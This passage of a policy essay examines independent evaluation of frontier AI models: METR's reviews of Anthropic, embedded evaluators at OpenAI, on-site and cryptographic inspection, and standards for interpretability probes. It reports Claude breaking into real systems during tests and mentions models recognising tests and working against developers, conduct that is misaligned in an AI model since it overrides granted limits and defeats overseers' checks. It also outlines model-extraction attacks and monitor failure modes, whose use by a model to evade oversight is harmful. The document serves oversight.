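where *p*₁ is the probability of the answer's first token and each later *p* is the probability of the next token given those before it. One pass through the model replaces thousands of samples, though only for an answer whose wording the evaluator has already thought of.

White-box access should help evaluators find dangers nobody has thought of, since they can search the model's internal states as well as its prompts. The evidence for this comes mostly from open models. Few outsiders have been allowed to look inside closed models, so how much more they would find there is still a guess.

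Charnock and colleagues also expect fewer false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun doubtful tests. If companies keep old versions of a model available, a second team can repeat the first team's work.

Outside access poses real risks to the company, because even token scores can reveal part of a model's design, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024. A model's last step multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The resulting score lists can vary in only *d* independent ways, no matter how many an outsider collects. Counting those ways reveals *d*, the model's width, which companies usually keep secret. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in the worst case could help someone reconstruct some of the weights.

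Evaluators could also misuse a version without safeguards, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or leak the tricks they found to bypass the safety filters. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them.

Developers and outside evaluators are both short of staff. Charnock and colleagues worry about whether developers have enough people to set up safeguards and supervise visitors. The team METR sent to Anthropic this autumn has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). White-box work would also require specialists whom developers want to hire.

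### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Ordinary practice is still closer to AL1. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) could use the model and see its reasoning for 10 business days, half the time the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

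METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three METR staff examined that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved its methodology but did not change its conclusions.

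According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). That affirmation deserves less weight than it seems to, because reviewers who have only a report can judge whether the evidence described supports the conclusion, but not whether the company described it correctly or left something out. They also can't run a probe on the model.

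A company's account of its own models may omit problems the company doesn't know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in. A reviewer who had only the July account would have had no reason to suspect a fourth case. Preparing for an outside inspection exposed the problem before the inspectors had read anything.

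An evaluator's own evidence can add to what a developer reports. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for having a small sample and for treating a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, had since supported it.

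By November METR had far more access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

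Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so a second expert would want to see it.

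### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic writes that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

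"Employee-like" doesn't specify whether an evaluator can read a model's activations, which is what matters most for interpretability. An employee on Anthropic's interpretability team can, while one in the accounts department presumably can't. Anthropic had admitted a month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

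OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four partners: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to "analyze model internals", according to the announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The researchers will mainly monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Their work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

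The terms for Transluce are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. The list does not include activations. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

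| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator sees | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic may redact; METR may say that it did |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
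| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, reasoning, tests and transcripts | OpenAI may ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Findings go first to OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's arrangement seems to go beyond anything Charnock and colleagues knew of in January, so in that sense access has improved quickly. But Goodfire, which has the clearest permission to study a closed model's internals, is there to help the developer improve the model, while Transluce, whose job is to assess the developer's tests, will mostly read text.

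### Whether a paid partner is an independent auditor

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI's description of the role is accurate, he is right, whatever the financial terms. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI, which owns the model, whereas an auditor's report is for people who cannot see the evidence themselves. Goodfire's work could therefore make OpenAI's models safer without giving regulators or customers any assurance.

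Goodfire also has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as backed by Anthropic, so a competitor of OpenAI has a stake in a company that studies OpenAI's models. OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire. Neither tie proves bias, but Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity in the developer wouldn't cover either one because it doesn't address a developer's interest in an evaluator.

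Accenture is the clearest example of a paid evaluator. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in businesses trusting AI, because it helps them adopt it.

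Payment alone doesn't disqualify an auditor. Companies pay the accountants who check their books, and the public accepts this because the law limits the accountants' other ties to the client and punishes false reports. An auditor that refuses payment may still lack independence. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides what they may see.

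METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

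Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour, and is right that it lacks authority. The doubts about its independence are harder to reconcile with what it has published, since an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to write that the company's evidence was inadequate or that its models may have crossed a warning threshold. METR has behaved independently so far, but its access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

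These arrangements may soon have to satisfy the White House Accord, which calls for an outside check on each company's controls. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four partnerships as fulfilling its promises under the accord. Apollo will provide such a check by assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. Goodfire's work would qualify only if someone outside OpenAI can rely on its findings.

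### Inspecting a model without taking its weights away

Engineers have proposed several ways for outsiders to examine a model while the company keeps its secrets.

**On-site work** is the simplest option. Evaluators come to the company's offices, use its machines and leave without the weights. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called this the preferred format but thought it "currently unfeasible". It has since advanced further in practice than the other options, as the work at Anthropic and OpenAI shows. But the company chooses whom to admit and may be able to watch which tests the evaluators run.

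**Remote analysis** keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets evaluators query it through a controlled connection. An evaluator might send 2,000 labelled prompts and a trained probe, and get back only the share of deceptive answers the probe missed and the share of honest ones it wrongly flagged. Those two percentages reveal almost nothing about the weights, but evaluators who could ask unlimited questions might still piece together secrets, as Carlini's attack did with token scores. The developer can limit the number of questions or add a little random noise to each answer, a technique called differential privacy, although noise makes very low error rates harder to measure. Most of the engineering exists because companies already offer models through such connections. The evaluator still has to trust that the company ran the test on the right model and returned the true result.

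**Secure enclaves** reduce that need for trust. An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The company loads the weights and the evaluator loads the test. The chip then issues a signed statement of which program is running, which both sides check, and the enclave releases only the agreed result. The company never sees the test prompts, so it can't train the model to pass them. Chip makers already sell processors with this feature, but Charnock and colleagues write that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

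**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and produces a proof that the result came from the same weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This is the least mature option for frontier models, because producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. A proof also covers only the calculation. It could establish that a probe gave a score of 0.93, but not that the probe detects deception or that customers are using the model with that fingerprint.

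Enclaves and proofs suit tests whose steps both sides can agree on in advance, such as measuring a probe's error rate, but are much less suited to exploration. For example, the investigators who traced Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers did not know at the start which activations or training examples they would need to read. Investigators doing this kind of work probably have to be on site, at least for now.

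### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for inspection

Developers give two main reasons for limiting what outsiders learn. Anthropic writes that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its November redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one for a company worried about a race to build dangerous systems.

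Evaluators want more access because without it they could miss a danger or have to repeat the company's account of it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes that people question both the state of evaluation science and evaluators' independence. More access would help with the science, but it could make independence harder to maintain if evaluators spend months beside the people they assess and need their permission to return.

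The two sets of reasons conflict less than they seem to. Developers have strong reasons not to hand over weights or publish training methods, but much weaker reasons not to let a vetted evaluator run a probe on the company's own machines, since only an error rate needs to leave. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach of developers today because existing safeguards can handle most of its risks. They are more cautious about AL3, but working on-site removes much of the risk of theft that makes AL3 seem extreme.

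Secrecy is weakest as a reason for refusing outside access when a company has already published a result from inside its own model. Anthropic has published how often its natural language autoencoder found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. If Anthropic let METR repeat that measurement in the company's offices, competitors would learn little new, and the public would have a second opinion on a figure that so far only Anthropic can check.

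## What standards bodies and practitioners would have to do

An evaluator who is allowed to read a model's activations still needs to know which test to run and what result counts as a pass. Standards bodies could settle some of this now, and developers, auditors and regulated companies could settle more of it themselves without waiting for new standards or laws.

### What is settled enough for a formal standard

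The easiest first step is to agree on vocabulary, because NIST and researchers mean different things by "interpretability". A short standard could define that term, along with "post-hoc explanation", "probe" and "causal test", and the definitions would probably outlast most of today's tools.

A standard could also list what anyone who reports a result from inside a model must disclose. For a probe, the list would include the exact version of the model, the layer, the source of the labelled examples, the number held back for testing, and the variants tried and dropped. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology. Microarray experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and a 2001 guideline called MIAME sets out the minimum that researchers should report about them so that others can interpret and repeat them.

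Such a standard should require counts as well as percentages. A developer might truthfully report no false alarms after testing a probe on 300 harmless conversations. If the probe's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* harmless conversations is

*P*(no false alarms) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

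The steps for validating a result are also fairly settled, at least in outline. Lan and colleagues list several that they call well known. Researchers should test a method on randomly chosen examples and publish the failures. They should also run it where it ought to fail, such as on a random model or scrambled labels, because a method that still "finds" something there isn't measuring what they think it is. They should follow a probe with an intervention, repeat activation patching with several sets of prompts and report how much the results vary, and check how many instances of a concept a sparse autoencoder feature misses.

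The rest, including the choice of tool, the layer, the threshold and the test examples, belongs in specifications that a small group can revise within months. This fits Roberts and Ziosi's split between settled and new matters. The test examples need replacing most often, because a model may learn them during training.

### How researchers could check one another's claims

Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to build the review system that such standards would draw on. Useful criticism is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers cannot find it and owners can delete it. Many researchers never write up failed replications or small corrections because these are often too minor for a separate paper.

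Their remedy is "continuous reviewing" on a shared platform, which would complement peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments with the code, and others could comment or continue the work at any time. The platform would record each person's contributions, so that someone who spent a month checking another team's result could show that work to an employer.

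Guidelines would come from these discussions. Suppose a researcher proposes that every claim about a circuit should pass a particular test, citing a study in which the test exposed an error. Another researcher replies that the study had a flaw, and a third posts a new experiment that supports the test anyway. An auditor deciding whether to require the test could read the argument and its evidence on one page, and would see if researchers later changed their minds.

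Lan and colleagues also propose software that traces each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The claim that a probe detects deception might assume that the labels were right, that the test examples were new to the probe, and that the results carry over to real conversations. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If somebody later showed that the labels were wrong, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following it. AI agents could trace these dependencies and rerun code, but people would check the agents' work and make the final judgement.

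Lan and colleagues warn against turning the guidelines into checklists, because a study that ticks every box may give a "false sense of rigor". They would limit the guidelines to minimum requirements, treat them as one consideration among many, and have people test and refine the system in practice before trusting it.

The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues say its success depends on getting them. It also suits open models better than closed ones, since outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on Claude's activations. But regulators can't easily judge which interpretability results are sound, and this is the most developed plan for helping researchers tell them which ones are.

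### Trying out a test before it becomes a rule

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from particular duties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since copied it, according to Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. The AI Act was the first EU law to require member states to set up sandboxes.

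Deckenbrunnen and colleagues distinguish regulatory sandboxes from technical sandboxes, which are environments for measuring properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias, with or without a regulator present. A company could use a technical sandbox to assess its own system, to take part in a regulatory sandbox, or to prepare for certification by an independent body. The "bathtub" is a diagram from sociology that shows how rules for a whole society change what individuals do, and how their combined actions change the society. In the AI version, companies produce the test evidence, national authorities and the AI Office collect it, and the European Commission can change the rules, though one company's result is too weak a signal to change anything by itself.

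Standards bodies have good reason to standardise reporting before anything else, because the AI Office cannot compare results if every sandbox uses its own form. Suppose twelve companies in five countries each bring a detector of personal data to a national sandbox, where staff run it on examples its makers have not seen and record the misses and false alarms. With a shared reporting form, the Office can use the twelve results to find out whether a false-alarm limit of 0.01% is realistic before anyone makes it compulsory.

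Some companies are reluctant to join regulatory sandboxes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report fears that a sandbox would not protect a company from penalties under other laws, such as medical device rules, and there are few success stories to reassure them. The AI Act requires sandboxes to support tools for testing and explainability, but in practice some concentrate on legal advice. Sandboxes will do little for interpretability unless they can work with model activations as well as documents.

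NIST has tried to save time at the drafting stage. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, its staff collect comments from anyone who wants to contribute, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and give it to a standards body to develop. The subjects include model and data documentation, and testing and evaluation methods. The approach could help because drafting took most of the 41 months that Europe's quality management standard needed. It also lets a researcher contribute a few pages without joining a committee for two years. The standards body still has to reach consensus, and may rewrite the draft.

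A zero draft on internal monitoring would need realistic test data. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives Tiedrich's own views, describes two common faults in AI evaluations: inflated scores and test conditions that differ from real use. A probe tested only on invented examples may have both faults. Tiedrich also sees agreement emerging that the evaluation gap needs closing, even among countries that regulate AI very differently. Countries could therefore share a testing method and each decide whether to require it.

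### The standards body that three developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a standards body of their own. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for one in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He wanted it modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Within a week, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator.

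The government plan then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order, but that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Officials told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

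The group's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had apparently not launched by early December.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide who qualifies as an outside auditor, but that nobody has yet explained how it would enforce them. 李 adds that the working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that the center has enough resources. The first round of evaluations would probably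 leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Critics also worry that the authority could become a barrier to competitors.

The plan has a large advantage for interpretability because the three companies own the closed models and employ many of the people who know how to interpret them, whereas the traditional committees have worked largely without OpenAI. The companies' engineers could agree on a specification for a probe in weeks. But the companies would be writing a test they have to pass themselves. The result would deserve more trust if outside evaluators and customers helped choose the thresholds, and if the body published each specification in full so that Meta or a university could criticise it.

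### An example of a specification

The table below is a hypothetical example for a bank whose customer-service assistant can look up account records. A probe reads the model's activations once a reply is complete but before the customer sees it. If the probe detects another customer's personal data, an employee checks the reply.

| Item | Requirement (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe detects replies that contain another customer's personal data. The claim covers no other harm. |
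| Model | The report names the model version, its instructions, its connected tools and the layer the probe reads. |
| Test data | Someone other than the probe's developer collects 1,000 replies that leak data and 100,000 that do not, in every language the assistant uses, and keeps them secret. |
| Detection | The probe flags at least 900 of the 1,000 leaks. |
| Highest false-alarm rate | The limit is 0.01%. The probe passes if it flags no more than 4 of the 100,000 harmless replies. |
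| Cheaper alternative | A text filter takes the same test. The bank adopts the probe only if it catches at least 50 leaks that the filter misses. |
| Sanity check | The same kind of probe, trained on shuffled labels, does no better than chance. |
| Causal check | Testers suppress the direction the probe reads while the model rewrites 200 leaking replies. Leaks fall by at least half, and by more than when testers suppress a random direction. |
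| Retesting | The tester repeats everything after any change to the weights, and the detection test after any change to the instructions or tools. |
| Training | The developer does not train the model on the probe's scores. |
| Who can repeat it | An auditor chosen by the bank or its regulator repeats the test on the developer's machines, takes away only the counts, and publishes whether they agree. |
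| Expiry | Approval ends after 12 months, or after 3 if the probe fails the causal check. |

A probe whose true false-alarm rate is exactly at the 0.01% limit would flag 10 of the 100,000 harmless replies on average. It would have only about a 3% chance of flagging four or fewer and passing, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is below the limit. However, some good probes would also fail. One with a true rate of 0.005% would fail 56% of the time, and a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a rate of about 0.002%. These figures hold only if the replies are unrelated, because a hundred versions of the same complaint about a lost card provide hardly more evidence than one.

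If one reply in 10,000 would leak data, about half the replies that reach an employee would contain a real leak, by the same arithmetic as in the harmful conversations example. The probe could still miss one leak in ten, so the bank would need other safeguards, such as limits on which records the assistant can open.

Comparing the probe with a text filter keeps a company from adopting the probe just because it sounds more advanced. A simple filter finds phone numbers easily but cannot identify whose they are. The probe might do better, because the model may represent which customer's record a number came from. If the test shows that the probe does no better, the bank should use the filter.

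A monitor can work without passing the causal check, because a probe can detect something by reading a by-product that the model doesn't use, so failing the check shortens the approval instead of ending it. The bank should retest such a probe sooner because it may stop working without warning when conversations change, while a probe that reads something the model uses will probably keep working.

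The same form would not work for a hidden objective, because nobody can collect 1,000 genuine examples with known answers. Testers could use models with planted flaws, but the claim would then have to be limited to detecting planted flaws of a particular kind. A customer reading the certificate would at least see how narrow the claim was.

### What developers and auditors would do differently

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. A developer could address all of these gaps with a specification. Before the test, it would write down what result would delay a release and who can order the delay. If it waited until it had seen the score, it would be tempted to loosen the threshold.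 It would also publish failed tests, because an outsider who sees only successes cannot tell whether a probe passed on the first attempt or the twentieth.

The developer would then have to fit the test into its wider risk management. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared developers' frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree and differ. Such a comparison could help a company decide, for example, whether a probe's results belong with its assessment of a risk or with the controls meant to reduce it.

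Auditors would have to refuse vague claims. If a company says it monitors its model's activations "appropriately", the auditor should ask for the specific claim, the test data and the counts, and should report it if the company has none. Competition makes this difficult. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for auditors under the White House Accord, partly because careless firms can undercut careful ones. The writer, an auditor, has a business interest in such rules, but the problem is real. A careful audit that needs 100,000 test replies will cost more than a review of documents, and a customer who sees only the two certificates may not know the difference.

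Auditors also need to learn how often they are wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditors on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, the model always had a planted flaw, so the results could not show how often auditors report a flaw in a model that has none. Auditors could measure this with ten open-weight models, five of them with a planted flaw. Each of five teams would examine all ten without knowing which were which, giving 25 chances to miss a flaw and 25 chances to report one that isn't there. Even if nobody made a false report, the earlier formula would show only that the false-report rate was below about 12%, and that bound could be too low because teams that use the same methods might make the same mistakes. It would still be far more informative than having no estimate, and the trial would not need access to any company's secrets.

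Even a good audit can find a fault that nobody then fixes. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing also needs standards for measurement, ways to tell the right people about failed checks, a duty to correct faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, the testing could become a "checkbox exercise". In the illustration, the bank should therefore decide in advance who switches off the assistant if the probe fails a retest.

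### A bank as an early user

Banks are a natural place to try this, because supervisors already expect them to test the models they rely on. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, Nassr and Mueller (2026) explain that financial regulation in OECD countries is broadly technology-neutral, so existing requirements cover AI without a new law. But firms and the bodies that evaluate them find the requirements hard to apply. They struggle to validate complex models, explain outputs and say what "human in the loop" means in practice.

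Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, have developed a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) describes the method, which they discussed in a Risk.net podcast in October 2026. In a 2025 paper, they tried interpretability tools on financial tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and on detecting bias and invented statements. Their work is some evidence that a regulated company can want such tools before any rule requires them. Unlike Goodfire or Lexsi Labs, a bank would mainly use the tools rather than sell them.

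The method's error rates in the bank's own work matter more to a supervisor than its existence. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to summarise customers' complaints, and a monitor flags summaries when the model's activations suggest an invented detail. Staff check 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged summaries by hand. If 20% of the flagged summaries contain an error and only 2% of the others do, the monitor is useful for deciding which summaries an employee should read. The bank can establish this without proving anything about how the model reasons.

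Existing British rules on model risk could accommodate such evidence. The Bank of England's principles, which took effect in May 2024, expect large banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the developers validate them, and add controls where a model has known weaknesses. A monitor could be one of those controls, and its results could help the validators judge the model.

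But the monitor would probably count as a model too, since it turns data into a numerical score. It would then need its own inventory entry and validation by people who did not build it. This would add work for the bank's analysts, but it would also provide the independent check that interpretability tools usually lack. Model-risk rules may be the closest existing arrangement to what critics of governance say is missing, although they arose from concern about financial models rather than AI safety.

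Access is the main obstacle. Companies that rent a closed model would have to switch to an open-weight one or arrange, as Hodgkin suggested, for the supplier to run the probe and share only its signals. The contract could also let an auditor repeat the test at the highest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. A small firm would have little bargaining power, but several large banks might get these terms if they all asked for them, and a shared specification would let them do that.

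### Whether early standards would lock in weak methods

Early standards could do harm. If a committee approves a weak probe, companies may keep using it because it is approved, and customers may trust the certificate more than they would have trusted the company's word. Researchers might also stop looking for better methods if auditors accept only the old one.

Expiry dates help with the first of these problems, and standards bodies already use them. An ISO Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than a full standard and quicker to produce, lasts for three years and can be extended only once, for up to three more. After that, ISO has to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. Interpretability changes fast enough to justify shorter periods, such as the 12 months in the illustration. Renewal should require results on new test examples, since otherwise a committee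 may renew each document out of habit.

Tests that don't depend on the method help even more. In the illustration, evaluators could run the same test on a text filter, a probe and a natural language autoencoder, using the same replies. If researchers invent something better next year, evaluators can test that too without amending the document. Only the causal and sanity checks are specific to probes, and a committee could keep those in an annex. A specification written this way in 2024 would not have favoured sparse autoencoders over the simpler methods that later did better.

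This reply works only where the tester knows the right answers. For personal data, anyone can read the model's output and check whose number it contains. For a hidden objective, there is no answer key, so a neutral test would only compare how well methods find flaws that somebody planted. Critics of early standards are right to object to pass marks there. A committee could still standardise how researchers report their results, because a reporting rule does not declare any method good enough.

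False comfort is harder to prevent than obsolete methods, since it depends on what people infer from a certificate. Lan and colleagues' warning about checklists applies, but an auditor or insurer often needs a yes or a no. A reasonable compromise would be to set pass marks for error rates and require a written opinion on whatever cannot be counted, especially how closely the test resembles real use. The certificate should also state its main result on the first page, for example that the probe missed 80 of 1,000 leaks. Doing without a standard would not prevent false comfort either, since companies already reassure customers about their monitoring without one.

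### What can be done without new law

The steps below run from easiest to hardest, based on how many people have to agree to each. The order does not reflect how much each step would improve safety.

| Step | Who can take it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish counts, failures and test conditions with every result from inside a model | Each developer or research group | Embarrassing results |
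| 2. Run blind trials of auditors on open-weight models | Auditors, universities, government AI institutes | Money and staff time |
| 3. Ask suppliers for tested monitors, and validate them under existing model-risk rules | Banks and other regulated firms | Suppliers may refuse access |
| 4. Agree on a shared specification for one checkable harm | The signatories of the White House Accord, or the planned industry body | Companies set their own test |
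| 5. Collect comparable results in sandboxes and Model Reports | European regulators, under the AI Act and its Code | Few staff who can assess the tools |
| 6. Adopt standards for vocabulary, reporting and validation | ISO, CEN and CENELEC | Consensus takes years |
| 7. Give evaluators a right of access and make companies correct serious faults | Legislatures | Needs new law |

Step 4 has the nearest deadline. The companies that signed the accord are due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan reports that they agreed the date with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Eight weeks is too little time to write a good specification for detecting deception, but enough to adopt one for a harm that testers can observe, such as leaked personal data. The companies could also adopt the reporting rules in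 step 1 for every internal monitor they already use, including experimental ones, without setting a pass mark for any of them.

Step 6 should start at the same time as the earlier steps because it takes longest. A project that began in January 2027 and took ISO's usual 18 to 36 months would finish between July 2028 and January 2030. If it covered only vocabulary, reporting and validation, a new tool released in the meantime would be unlikely to make it obsolete, and the drafters could use whatever the blind trials and sandboxes had found.

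Step 7 is last because voluntary arrangements cannot replace it. A developer can withdraw an evaluator's access or ignore a failed test, and a standards body run by developers has limited power to stop its own members. Legislators could change this by giving qualified evaluators a right to repeat any internal test that a company relies on to claim its model is safe, and by requiring the company to fix a serious fault or explain publicly why it has not. They would not have to choose a probe or a false-alarm rate to do this.
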